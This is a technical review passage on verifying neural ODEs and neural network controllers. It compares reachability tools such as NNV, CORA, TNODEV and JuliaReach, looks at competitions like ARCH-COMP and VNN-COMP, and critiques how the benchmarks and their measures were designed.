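FI-ODE, the method behind the segway proof, also works for images. Huang and colleagues use the image as a fixed parameter of the differential equation instead of as its starting state. The state is a list η of ten class probabilities that add up to 1. Every class starts at 0.1, and the probabilities then change in a way that depends on the image. The class with the largest probability at the end is the prediction.

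For an image of class y, Huang and colleagues define

V(η) = 1 − (η_y − the largest other probability)

V is below 1 when class y is ahead and equals 1 when y ties for first place. The starting state is such a tie. If V is falling at every tie, the state moves into the region where y is ahead and can't leave. Huang and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that the final prediction is then y, whatever the integration time.

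The proof needs a safety margin to cover altered images as well. Because the network's layers are orthogonal, changing the image by a distance ε changes the velocity dη/dt by at most ε. The slope of V is at most √2, so the rate at which V falls changes by at most √2ε. If V falls faster than √2ε at every tie for the original image, it still falls there for every image within distance ε. For ε = 0.1, the required rate is about 0.14. Huang and colleagues check the condition on a finite grid of ties and add a further margin to cover the points in between.

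This requires some limit on the Lipschitz constant. Without one, even a small image network can have a Lipschitz bound of around 10⁸. The required rate would then be about 14 million instead of 0.14, which is impossible to train for. Huang and colleagues found that adding a Lipschitz bound to the training loss worked about as well as orthogonal layers but needed more computation and more careful tuning.

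On all 10,000 MNIST test images, FI-ODE proved robustness for 95.75% at ε = 0.1 and 81.65% at ε = 0.2, with 99.35% of the unaltered images classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs, it proved robustness for 42.27% of images at ε = 0.141, with 78.34% of the unaltered images classified correctly.

These values of ε have a different meaning from those for GAINS. FI-ODE limits the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.1 allows one pixel to change by 25.5 grey levels, or all 784 by 0.91 levels each. For the same ε, GAINS allows all 784 to change by 25.5 levels at once.

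The different sets can still be ordered, and the table lists them from smallest to largest. The farthest point in the half-level box is √784 × 0.5/255, or about 0.055, from the original image, so the box lies inside FI-ODE's ball of radius 0.1. That ball lies inside GAINS's box for changes of 0.1.

| Method | Permitted change | Training | Images tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV, medium network | 0.5 grey levels in every pixel | Ordinary | 50 | 60% |
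| NNV 2.0, medium network | 0.5 grey levels in every pixel | Ordinary | 50 | 100% |
| FI-ODE | Euclidean distance of 0.1 | For verification | 10,000 | 95.75% |
| GAINS | 25.5 grey levels in every pixel | For verification | 1,000 | 89.0% |

The table shows that suitable training can make it possible to prove that the classification of most MNIST images stays the same under changes far larger than those in the 2026 comparison. FI-ODE's proofs at a distance of 0.2 cover changing every pixel by one grey level. The table doesn't rank the verifiers, because each result is for a different network or training method.

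Huang and colleagues also tested which parts of their training mattered on CIFAR-10. Without the limit on the Lipschitz constant, they could not prove any image robust, although 74.81% withstood attack. Removing only the sampling near the ties lowered the share of images proved robust from 42.27% to 41.43%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 78.34% to 73.15%.

Huang and colleagues claim the strongest results overall among ODE-based models, but monotone equilibrium networks, related models whose output is the fixed point of an equation, may do better on MNIST. One verifier for these networks proved 99 of 100 images robust at a distance of 0.1. It required too much computation to test a larger sample. With only 100 images, the true rate could be as low as about 94%, so the comparison with FI-ODE's 95.75% is inconclusive.

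### Plankton pictures

The most practical application so far is a plankton classifier. In *Robustness Verification of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle-based Plankton Classifier*, Sayed, Meyer and colleagues (2026) introduced a neural ODE that classifies plankton in pictures from SilCam, a camera that photographs particles in seawater. Noise and non-biological particles often cause mistakes in ordinary convolutional classifiers, which biologists then have to find by hand. Sayed and colleagues used reachability analysis to verify their model's robustness to environmental disturbances, and they propose using the verifier as an automatic filter for ambiguous pictures.

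Such a filter identifies stable predictions, which may still be wrong. If the model confidently misclassifies an air bubble as a plankton species, small changes to the picture may not alter the answer, and the mistake passes the filter. A loose verifier can also flag pictures that the model classifies correctly and robustly. With TNODEV's success rate on the small MNIST network, 42% of pictures would go to a biologist. The time saved therefore depends on how many of the model's errors the filter catches and how many correct predictions it flags.

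## How are comparisons between the tools designed?

Researchers rank verifiers by running them on the same model, with the same input set and property. They also have to choose the time horizon, each tool's settings, the time limit, the computer and the scoring method, and any of these choices can change which tool ranks first.

Running times can't easily be corrected even for differences between computers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues in 2022 and Sayed and colleagues in 2026 both used NNV to verify the small and medium MNIST classifiers against perturbations of half a grey level. The 2022 study used a desktop with an Intel i7-7700 processor, and the 2026 study used a 16-core AMD Ryzen. The average time per image fell by 22% on the small network but by only 6% on the medium one. The images and the version of NNV also changed, so no single factor converts one paper's times into the other's.

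### Measures of tightness

The simplest measure of an enclosure's size is its volume, but volumes are hard to interpret in many dimensions. An enclosure that is twice too wide in each of twelve directions has 4,096 times the volume of the true set. Sayed and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean width,

μ(Ω) = Vol(Ω)^(1/n)

where n is the number of dimensions. This is the side length of a cube with the same volume as Ω. The n-th root can hide a large error in one coordinate. If a five-dimensional box is ten times too wide in one coordinate and exact in the others, μ is only 1.58 times too large, but that one coordinate may be what keeps the box from fitting into the safe set.

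A set can also have almost no volume without being small. The line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has zero area, so μ is zero, yet both coordinates range from 0 to 1.

This affects the 2026 comparison of TNODEV, NNV and CORA. For CORA, Sayed and colleagues computed the volume of the zonotope itself. For NNV, they used the smallest box around the star set, because computing the exact volume of a star set takes too much computation in higher dimensions. After its turn of 45 degrees, the square from the wrapping example has an area of 4 as a zonotope, so μ is 2. As a star set, it would be assigned the area of its bounding box, which is 8, so μ would be 2.83. NNV would look 41% looser than CORA although the two sets are identical. Using bounding boxes for all three tools would avoid this, and the bounding box of a zonotope is quick to compute.

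Listing the widths of the bounding box one by one shows which coordinates are loose. It leaves out how the coordinates vary together.

None of these measures shows how much of an enclosure is excess, because the true reachable set is unknown. Researchers can estimate the excess by simulating sample trajectories and dividing the area or volume of the enclosure by that of the region the samples cover, but gaps in the sampling make the verifier look worse. Suppose the reachable set and its enclosure are the same five-dimensional box. Ten random points from it span on average 82% of each side, so the box around them has only about 37% of the volume, and the ratio is about 2.7 even though the enclosure is exact. With 100 points the ratio drops to about 1.1. If the area is computed in only two of the coordinates, the ratio also does not measure excess in the others.

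### Which measure fits which property

If the safe set S is a box, only the bounding box of Ω matters, but a wider box can prove safety when a narrower one doesn't. Suppose a variable can reach any value in [0, 1] and the safe range is [−5, 1.1]. The enclosure [−2, 1.05] proves safety, while the narrower enclosure [0, 1.2] doesn't because its upper bound exceeds 1.1. A comparison for this kind of property should therefore report how far each bound is from the safe limit on its side.

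Classification robustness depends on the smallest lead, which is the minimum over Ω of the true class's logit minus that of any rival. In the two-class example from the first section, the smallest box around the reachable logits has an area of 1 and fails to prove robustness. The reachable logits also lie in a larger set, with an area of 4.75, where the logits add up to between −5 and 5 and the true class leads by between 0.05 and 1. This larger set does prove robustness.

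### The four-tool comparison of 2022

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE with Flow\*, JuliaReach and GoTube. GoTube's enclosures hold only with a chosen level of confidence. They set no safety property and measured how long each tool took to compute reachable sets, with a limit of two hours per run. The table gives the times in seconds. The margin is the uncertainty in the starting values, and a dash means the tool produced no result.

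| System | Horizon (s) | Margin | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | 0.01 | 4.0 | – | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Linear spiral | 10 | 0.05 | 3.7 | – | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Linear spiral | 10 | 0.1 | 3.7 | – | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | 0.01 | – | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | 0.05 | – | 106.7 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | 0.1 | – | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
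| FPA | 0.5 | 0.01 | – | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| FPA | 2.5 | 0.01 | – | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| FPA | 10 | 0.01 | – | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 0.1 | 0.0001 | – | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cartpole | 1 | 0.0001 | – | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| Cartpole | 2 | 0.0001 | – | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

The paper calls JuliaReach the fastest tool "across the board", but it was fastest in only six of the twelve rows. Flow\* and NNVODE were fastest in three each. On the fixed-point attractor (FPA), NNVODE was faster than JuliaReach at a horizon of 0.5 seconds, slower at 2.5 seconds, and almost four times as fast at 10 seconds. A comparison at only one of these horizons could have favored either tool.

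JuliaReach's first run on each spiral took longer than its later runs, even though it had the smallest input set. A likely reason is that Julia, the language JuliaReach is written in, compiles code when a program first uses it. If so, the first run's measured time includes compilation that later runs don't repeat.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they are "not experts on every tool". They tried about three to five combinations of settings for each benchmark and kept the best results. For their own tool, they had also run a separate test of four methods on the damped oscillator. They say they aimed to show large differences, such as one tool being 10 or 20 times faster than another. JuliaReach's advantage over NNVODE on cartpole, a factor of 21 to 29, meets that standard, but the small gaps on the spirals don't.

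Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the sizes of the sets only in plots. JuliaReach's enclosures were the smallest on every problem except the linear spiral, and GoTube's were usually the largest. GoTube's result depends heavily on the tolerance μ (unrelated to the geometric mean width), which scales the enclosure's radius. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set it to 1.5, whereas GoTube's developers had used 1.1 for their steered car. For cartpole, which has twelve dimensions, a factor of 1.5 enlarges the volume about 130 times, and a factor of 1.1 only about 3 times. A smaller tolerance would have made GoTube's enclosures tighter, but it would have required more samples and made GoTube even slower.

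### Can Flow\* handle nonlinear neural ODEs?

Flow\* can handle at least one nonlinear neural ODE, although the dashes in its column suggest that it can't handle any. In a later paper, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate trained a neural ODE with two state variables and three hidden layers of tanh neurons. Flow\* computed its reachable sets in 205 seconds.

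The horizon there was one second, compared with ten for the spirals, and a longer horizon gives the enclosures more time to grow. But the horizon can't be the whole explanation, because in 2022 Flow\* also timed out on half a second of the FPA and a tenth of a second of cartpole. Those systems have more variables, and the settings may also have contributed. On cartpole, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran Flow\* with polynomials of degree 8 to 30. A polynomial of degree 8 in the twelve starting values and time can have 203,490 terms. JuliaReach's polynomials were first-order in the starting values and fifth-order in time, which allows at most 78. Flow\* failed with these settings, but a Flow\* expert might have found better ones.

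The 2023 experiment also shows how the choice of baseline affects a result. Edwards and colleagues tested whether replacing a neural ODE with a simpler one, plus a proven bound on the difference, makes the analysis faster. Building and analysing the slowest of their three kinds of replacement took up to 138 seconds, compared with 205 seconds for the original. They wanted to use the same tool for both, and tools made for neural ODEs couldn't handle the replacement's added error term, so they used Flow\*. This isolates the effect of the replacement, but it doesn't show that the replacement is faster than the fastest direct method. JuliaReach had covered ten seconds of the nonlinear spiral in about 42 seconds, though on a different model and computer.

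### Choosing the question to suit the tool

When the tools have to prove a property, the choice of safe set can affect the result as much as the choice of tool. In the quarter-turn example, mixed monotonicity needed 16 cells to prove safety for a safe set 0.4 wide. If the safe set were 1 wide, the first box would fit without splitting. If it were 0.15 wide, the property would be false. Zonotopes can follow the rotation, so a single CORA call could prove safety for both the 0.4 and 1 widths.

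For the two spirals, Sayed and colleagues took the input set from the 2022 paper but chose the safe set themselves. For cruise control, they kept the original safety rule but widened each speed range to 2 metres per second, ten times the width in the competition version of the benchmark, so that splitting would be needed. These are reasonable ways to test whether refinement works, but they can't show how often an engineer would need it, because the researchers chose the problems to require it.

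Sayed and colleagues also tested only TNODEV on the six safe-set benchmarks, reasoning that no other tool offers the same complete procedure. But a tool without refinement can still prove a property if its first enclosure is tight enough. In a separate test on the nonlinear spiral, NNV and CORA produced enclosures about four times tighter than TNODEV's, so either might have proved the property in one call. Running them on the six properties would have shown whether refinement gave TNODEV an advantage or only made up for its looser enclosures.

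Researchers could shrink the safe set S in steps and report the smallest one that each tool can verify within a fixed time, which avoids picking a single set. For image classifiers, the equivalent is the largest change to an image that each tool can prove won't alter the predicted class.

### ARCH-COMP: experts for every tool

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of reachability tools, has a category for control loops with neural networks. Five tools took part in this category in 2025: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). Participants agreed on twelve benchmarks in an open forum, each team tuned its own tool, and all the tools ran on the same server. The organisers publish the code and deliberately don't rank the tools.

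This removes the main weakness of the 2022 comparison, but the results still depend on how each team approached a problem. To verify a controller for a single pendulum, JuliaReach's team split the starting set into 12 boxes, and the run took 11 seconds. NNV's team split it into 1,400 boxes, and the run took 99 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 0.6 seconds.

Teams can also change the problem. CORA's team verified a cartpole benchmark only after shrinking the starting range of every variable to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. The results table marks this as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach's team proved a quadrotor property for a starting set one hundredth as wide as the original in each direction, and the table marks that result as unknown. Counting verified results would therefore treat similar partial successes differently.

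immrax made the largest change, modeling a controller whose command changes continuously. The other tools model one that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. The pendulum controller updates every 0.05 seconds and has to bring the angle into a safe range within half a second. The other four tools proved that it does. With continuous updates, a simulation from one corner of the starting set does not reach the safe range in time, so immrax correctly reported a violation. For a second benchmark, on the attitude of a rigid body, the report's table lists a violation found by immrax, but the text states that immrax verified the property.

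The cruise control problem was easy for all the tools. JuliaReach took 0.6 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.5, CORA 3.1 and NNV 26.8. immrax, which uses interval methods related to TNODEV's, took 0.07 seconds on the continuous version of the problem.

In all twelve benchmarks, the controllers are ordinary feedforward networks and the plants follow equations written by hand, so neither is a neural ODE. Under immrax's assumption, each continuous-time loop becomes a differential equation with a network on its right-hand side, which Huang and colleagues would count as a neural ODE. But only immrax solved the problems in this form, so they don't allow a comparison between tools.

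Some of the benchmarks are much more demanding than the usual ones for neural ODEs. The ARCH-COMP cartpole starts with its position and angle anywhere within 0.1 of zero, a range 1,000 times as wide as in the twelve-variable cartpole with a neural ODE controller. The ARCH-COMP controller has to bring both to within 0.001 of zero by eight seconds and keep them there for two more.

The 2026 edition had four tools and again covered feedforward controllers. In its report, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) repeat an earlier warning that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools. The *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) confirms that all the tools in the competition again ran on the same hardware.

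### VNN-COMP: hidden test problems

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, ranks the tools. Under the 2025 rules described by Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test problems, which makes it harder to tune a tool to individual cases. Each team chose one of three cloud computers of equal cost, two of which had a graphics processor. The person who proposed a benchmark chose its time limits, up to a total of six hours. Tools earned no extra points for speed within those limits.

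On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, so a benchmark with few problems counts as much as one with many. A tool gets no points for a benchmark it skips. CORA entered nine of the sixteen benchmarks in the main track and still came fourth, ahead of NNV, which entered all sixteen. A tool's overall rank therefore depends on both how many kinds of network it supports and how well it handles them.

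Tool developers propose some of the benchmarks and vote on which ones go into the main track. The α,β-CROWN team, whose tool won, proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. The team removed most of the images for which an attack succeeded, along with those that a basic version of its own method could easily verify. This keeps easy problems from filling the benchmark, but the success rate on the remaining images doesn't apply to ordinary ones.

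None of the 25 benchmarks scored in 2025 requires a tool to enclose the trajectories of a neural ODE. The closest is probably LSNC-ReLU, in which a small ReLU network approximates a quadrotor's motion and a second network controls the quadrotor. The property to verify is a stability condition, which a verifier can check state by state without computing a reachable set, much as FI-ODE does for the segway.

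Part of the reason is that the competition requires networks in ONNX, a file format that describes a model as a graph of standard operations, none of which returns the exact solution of a differential equation. A neural ODE could be entered only with its solver's steps written out as layers. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon, and a tutorial on VNN-COMP's website still teaches people who propose benchmarks to supply ONNX files.

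## Which is faster and which is tighter: NNV, CORA or intervals?

On nonlinear neural ODEs, the interval method has been the fastest of the three, and CORA's zonotopes have had the smallest volume. NNV comes second on speed, but its enclosure was looser than the interval box on one of the two test systems. These results come from two comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, by Sayed and colleagues, who developed TNODEV. Both comparisons used the nonlinear spiral and the fixed-point attractor (FPA).

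### One call per tool

In the 2026 comparison, Sayed and colleagues had each tool compute a single enclosure, without splitting the input set. The table gives the time in seconds and the geometric mean width μ.

| Tool | Spiral, time | Spiral, μ | FPA, time | FPA, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV (box) | 0.30 | 2.031 | 0.32 | 0.030 |
| NNV 2.0 (star set) | 4.20 | 0.507 | 2.16 | 0.040 |
| CORA (zonotope) | 24.99 | 0.467 | 12.34 | 0.022 |

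TNODEV was 14 times as fast as NNV and 83 times as fast as CORA on the spiral. On the FPA, it was 7 and 39 times as fast.

The paper's conclusion calls TNODEV's enclosures "a bit looser", which understates the difference on the spiral. TNODEV's μ there is 4.3 times CORA's, so its box has about 19 times the area of CORA's zonotope. On the FPA, TNODEV's μ is 1.4 times as large, and because the set has five dimensions, its volume is almost five times as large. The published FPA widths have only two significant digits, so the true volume ratio could be anywhere from about 3.9 to 5.7.

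A box with a small μ can still fail to prove safety. The safe sets for the FPA and the spiral have μ values of 0.054 and 2.82, both well above those of TNODEV's boxes. TNODEV still had to split the input set on both systems because its first box did not fit inside the safe set. If the speed test and the proofs used the same final time, the boxes must have been too wide in particular coordinates or badly placed.

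### Why NNV and TNODEV swap places

NNV's enclosure was four times tighter than TNODEV's on the spiral but 1.3 times looser on the FPA. Sayed and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reachable set. The spiral rotates the input box, so an axis-aligned box must be large to contain the result, whereas the FPA's reachable set is closer to an axis-aligned box.

The measurements don't support the first half of this explanation. For NNV, Sayed and colleagues measured the smallest upright box around the star set, so an upright box with a μ of 0.507 contains every reachable state of the spiral. TNODEV's box is four times as wide. The shape of the final set can't explain the difference, so the excess must build up during the simulation, as it did in the quarter-turn example.

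On the FPA, both measurements again refer to boxes, so they are directly comparable. NNV's result was looser than TNODEV's, with about 4.2 times the volume. The FPA suits mixed monotonicity because the doubled system needs no shifts and uncertainty in x₁ and x₂ can't feed back through the other variables.

It's less clear that the FPA's reachable set is close to a box. The FPA's weight matrix consists of two blocks, A and BA, so apart from a tiny term, the velocity of (x₃, x₄, x₅) is always B times the velocity of (x₁, x₂). Unlike a box, a zonotope can represent this linear relation, which may be why CORA's volume is so much smaller.

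The reported volumes don't establish whether CORA or TNODEV is tighter for the property that Sayed and colleagues wanted to prove. The safe set for the FPA is a box, so only an enclosure's bounding box affects the proof, but the paper gives the volume of CORA's zonotope. CORA's bounding box could be smaller or larger than TNODEV's box.

NNV's area on the spiral is 1.18 times CORA's, but this small gap may come entirely from how area was measured. Both tools could have returned the same square, tilted by about 5 degrees, because the bounding box of such a square has about 1.18 times the square's area.

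### NNV and TNODEV both depend on CORA

NNV was about six times as fast as CORA on both systems, even though it handles a nonlinear ODE by calling CORA and then converting the result into a star set. With the same settings and the same version of CORA, NNV should take at least as long as CORA.

Different settings are the most likely reason. Longer time steps, for example, would make NNV faster and usually looser. The 2026 paper lists the tool versions but not their step sizes or zonotope orders. NNV also installs its own copy of CORA, which may differ from version 2025.1.1, which Sayed and colleagues used for CORA itself.

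The 2025 results make a real speed difference between the two tools look even less likely. The table shows how many times longer the slower tool took for a single call on the whole input set.

| Comparison | Spiral, 2025 | Spiral, 2026 | FPA, 2025 | FPA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV against intervals | 26 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| CORA against intervals | 30 | 83 | 16 | 39 |
| CORA against NNV | 1.1 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 5.7 |

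In 2025, CORA and NNV took almost the same time. A year later, NNV's times had fallen by a factor of four to six, while CORA's had changed by less than a third. A new computer would have affected both tools. The figure of 83 therefore describes one configuration of CORA, not how zonotopes compare with boxes in general.

TNODEV also uses CORA, to compute the reachable tube over which it bounds the Jacobian. It is unclear from the paper whether the 0.30 seconds include computing that tube. They can't include a CORA run like the one in the comparison, which took 25 seconds, so either the tube was much coarser and faster to compute, or its computation wasn't timed.

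The times for the full proofs are consistent with a tube that takes about two seconds per cell and isn't included in the 0.30 seconds. On the nonlinear spiral, each additional call in the splitting loop took about 2.4 seconds. The figure is the same for the FPA, where the naive rule made eight more calls than MSIR and took 19.3 seconds longer. On the linear spiral, an additional call took only about 0.15 seconds. A linear system's Jacobian is constant, so bounding it doesn't require a tube. This evidence is indirect, because TNODEV processes cells in parallel and other overheads could also differ between the systems.

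If a complete call does take 2.4 seconds, TNODEV is still ten times as fast as CORA on the spiral and five times as fast on the FPA. But it is only 1.7 times as fast as NNV on the spiral, and slightly slower than NNV on the FPA. Using global Jacobian bounds instead of a tube would avoid this extra time. The resulting box would be no looser on the FPA but might be looser on the spiral.

The shared code also makes agreement between the three tools weak evidence that an enclosure is correct. A mistake in CORA's method for nonlinear systems could affect CORA's zonotope, NNV's star set and the Jacobian bounds behind TNODEV's box all at once.

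### The nine variants of 2025

The 2025 comparison by Sayed and colleagues covered more methods: CORA on the full input set and on its boundary, NNV on the full set, and two interval methods from TIRA in three variants each. The time horizon was one second for the spiral and two seconds for the FPA. In the table, times are in seconds, and a lower looseness score means a tighter enclosure. The FPA scores are for three two-dimensional projections.

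| Method | Spiral, time | Spiral, score | FPA, time | x₁–x₂ | x₃–x₄ | x₄–x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 19.64 | 1.61 | 13.22 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.83 | 1.15 | 109.1 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| NNV 2.0, full set | 17.25 | 1.71 | 11.98 | 2.52 | 8.74 | 2.43 |
| Mixed monotonicity, one step | 0.66 | 24.59 | 0.83 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Mixed monotonicity, many steps | 63.13 | 24.59 | 25.41 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 |
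| Mixed monotonicity, boundary | 2.84 | 12.05 | 7.06 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Sampled-data, one step | 0.95 | 12.14 | 1.34 | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 |
| Sampled-data, many steps | 111.16 | 23.24 | 48.06 | 18.92 | 43.64 | 5.50 |
| Sampled-data, boundary | 4.35 | 12.14 | 12.76 | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 |

Some of these methods are poor choices at any time budget. Both interval methods with many steps were slower and much looser than CORA on the full set. On the FPA, mixed monotonicity in one step was faster than NNV and tighter in all three projections, so the 2026 reversal was already present in 2025. The largest difference was in the x₃–x₄ projection, where NNV's score was almost four times that of mixed monotonicity. CORA's scores there were close to 1 although NNV uses the same algorithms, which again suggests that settings or conversions explain NNV's looser results.

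CORA's boundary variant gave the lowest scores on both systems. It took 3.6 times as long as the full-set run on the spiral, whose input box has four sides, and 8.3 times as long on the FPA, whose input box has ten faces. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of faces.

### Where the factor of 131 comes from

In their slides on the 2025 work, Sayed and colleagues describe single-step mixed monotonicity as 25 times faster than CORA and 6 times faster than NNV on the spiral. On the FPA, they give factors of 131 and 14. Dividing the times in the table shows that these four numbers compare different variants:

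| Claimed factor | Times that give it | What the times measure |
|---|---|---|
| 25, spiral | 70.83 / 2.84 | CORA on the boundary, intervals on the boundary |
| 6, spiral | 17.25 / 2.84 | NNV on the full set, intervals on the boundary |
| 131, FPA | 109.1 / 0.83 | CORA on the boundary, intervals on the full set |
| 14, FPA | 11.98 / 0.83 | NNV on the full set, intervals on the full set |

The factor of 131 compares the interval method's fastest variant with CORA's slowest. The factor is 16 when both methods use the full input set and 15 when both use only its boundary. On the spiral, however, the slides understate the single-step interval variant's advantage because they list the slower boundary variant's time under its name. The single-step variant was actually 30 times faster than CORA and 26 times faster than NNV.

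### A score below 1

The poster and slides give the looseness scores without a formula. Each score appears to be the area of the enclosure divided by the area that simulated sample points cover. On the spiral, the interval method's score is 14 times NNV's. In 2026, TNODEV's box had 16 times the area of NNV's but only four times its μ. The score ratio is closer to the area ratio, so the scores behave like areas rather than widths.

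With such a formula, no correct enclosure should score below 1, yet CORA's boundary variant scored 0.99 in the x₃–x₄ projection of the FPA. A zonotope that contains all the sample points also contains their convex hull, so its area is at least as large as the hull's. Too few samples would not explain the 0.99, because they would only raise the score.

The missing interior does not explain this, even though that variant encloses only the boundary of the reachable set. From any interior point, moving along x₁ eventually leads to the boundary without changing x₃ or x₄. The boundary, and therefore its enclosure, covers the whole x₃–x₄ projection.

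That leaves two explanations. Sayed and colleagues may have measured the two areas differently, for instance by dividing the area of CORA's polygon by that of a box around the samples. A tilted square would then score 0.5 even with an exact enclosure, and all of CORA's scores would look better than those of the interval methods. Or some sample points may lie outside CORA's enclosure, which would be a soundness error. Checking whether each sample point lies inside would show which explanation is right. An inconsistent measure seems more likely, because 0.99 is so close to 1 and the other eleven CORA and NNV scores are all above it.

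For full-dimensional volumes, there is a better denominator than the region the samples cover. Liouville's formula states that the flow multiplies the volume around an input u by

exp( ∫₀ᵀ tr J(x(t)) dt )

where tr J is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian along the trajectory from u. Averaging this factor over random inputs and multiplying by the volume of the input set gives an estimate of the true volume, without any need for samples to reach the corners. For the circle equation, the trace is zero, so the factor is 1, as it should be for a rotation. The method doesn't give the size of the bounding box, but it could show how much of CORA's 0.022 on the FPA is excess.

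### Can splitting make up for a loose box?

A faster method leaves time to split the input set and compute an enclosure for each part. Splitting shrinks the excess but not the true reachable set, so matching a tighter method's width takes more parts than the ratio of the two widths suggests. In the quarter-turn example, the computed box was 0.96 wide, with 0.2 from the true set and 0.76 from excess. Cutting each side of the input into four reduces the excess to 0.19, so the enclosures together span 0.39.

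The 2025 scores for the spiral allow a rough estimate. If they are area ratios and the looseness is the same in both directions, the interval box was about 5.0 times as wide as the true set and NNV's enclosure about 1.3 times, so the interval method's excess width was about 13 times NNV's. Matching NNV everywhere would then take 13 × 13 = 169 parts, or 112 seconds at 0.66 seconds each, compared with 17 seconds for one NNV call. Sixteen processor cores in parallel could in theory cut the interval method's time to 7 seconds.

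The interval method works best when a property holds by a wide margin. For example, TNODEV proved the spiral's safety property with only two cells because the safe set left a wide margin. The tighter tools become more useful as the margin shrinks.

The number of variables also matters. In the time of one CORA call on the spiral, TNODEV can make 83 calls, enough to cut each of the two sides into nine parts. On the FPA it can make 39, which is only enough to cut each of the five sides in half. With twelve variables, even a thousandfold speed advantage isn't enough to halve every side, although the cartpole proof needed only 32 cells.

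This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 abstract's claim that the trade-off makes the method "particularly suited for high-dimensional, real-time, and safety-critical applications". That paper's two systems have two and five variables. On the ODE blocks of the MNIST classifiers, which have at least 676 variables, mixed monotonicity later proved nothing when all pixels could change. As for real time, one call takes 0.30 seconds, but the controller in the cruise control benchmark issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. Sayed plans to optimise the verifier for an underwater vehicle's hardware, which could reduce this time.

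Splitting also helps the tighter tools. Halving a cell roughly halves the excess of a mixed-monotonicity box but cuts CORA's linearisation error to about a quarter. CORA's first call may also include preparation, such as deriving formulas for the second derivatives of f, which it would need to do only once for all cells.

Related work shows that splitting can work well with interval methods. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, 2023) combines a doubled system like TNODEV's with partitioning of the input set, and its method matched the best existing verifiers on linear discrete-time systems. *Towards a Set-Based IVP Solver for ODEs on the GPU* (Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto) computes the flows of many small boxes in parallel on a graphics processor, which suits boxes because each one needs the same simple operations.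 Zhang and Yap guarantee a cover of the final set by boxes to within any accuracy the user chooses. They use many boxes because even the smallest single box around a reachable set can be too wide. None of these results compares intervals with CORA or NNV on a neural ODE.

### The missing experiment

The published times don't show which tool is fastest at deciding whether a property holds. With its best splitting rule, TNODEV took 10.78 seconds to prove the property of the nonlinear spiral and 34.50 seconds for the FPA. NNV computed its enclosure of the spiral in 4.20 seconds, and CORA computed its enclosure of the FPA in 12.34 seconds. If those enclosures fit inside the safe sets, they would have proved the same properties well before TNODEV did. NNV's enclosure of the FPA is less likely to fit, since it was looser than the TNODEV box that failed. Sayed and colleagues already had all four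 enclosures and could have checked them against the safe sets with almost no extra work.

A fair test would measure how long each tool takes to reach a verdict on the same property, with splitting allowed for all of them. TNODEV's modular design makes this practical because CORA or NNV could replace mixed monotonicity in its loop. The methods would then use the same simulations, splitting rules and parallel scheduler, so any difference would come from the enclosures.

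Several details could still decide the result. The time for TNODEV has to include computing the tube. CORA and NNV should be run with a range of step sizes and zonotope orders, and each tool should be tuned with the same effort. The safe set should shrink in steps, since a large one favours the fastest method. The test should record total processor time as well as elapsed time, because a method that makes many small calls benefits more from a computer with many cores. Including the twelve-variable cartpole would show whether the interval method's advantage holds in higher dimensions.

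The test should also include a combination of methods. A verifier could try the interval box on each cell first and call a tighter tool only if the box fails. A failed attempt takes 0.30 seconds, which adds 7% to the time of an NNV call on the spiral and about 1% to the time of a CORA call. When both methods have run, the verifier can also intersect their enclosures. Each enclosure contains every reachable state, so the intersection does too, and it may fit inside the safe set even when neither enclosure does.
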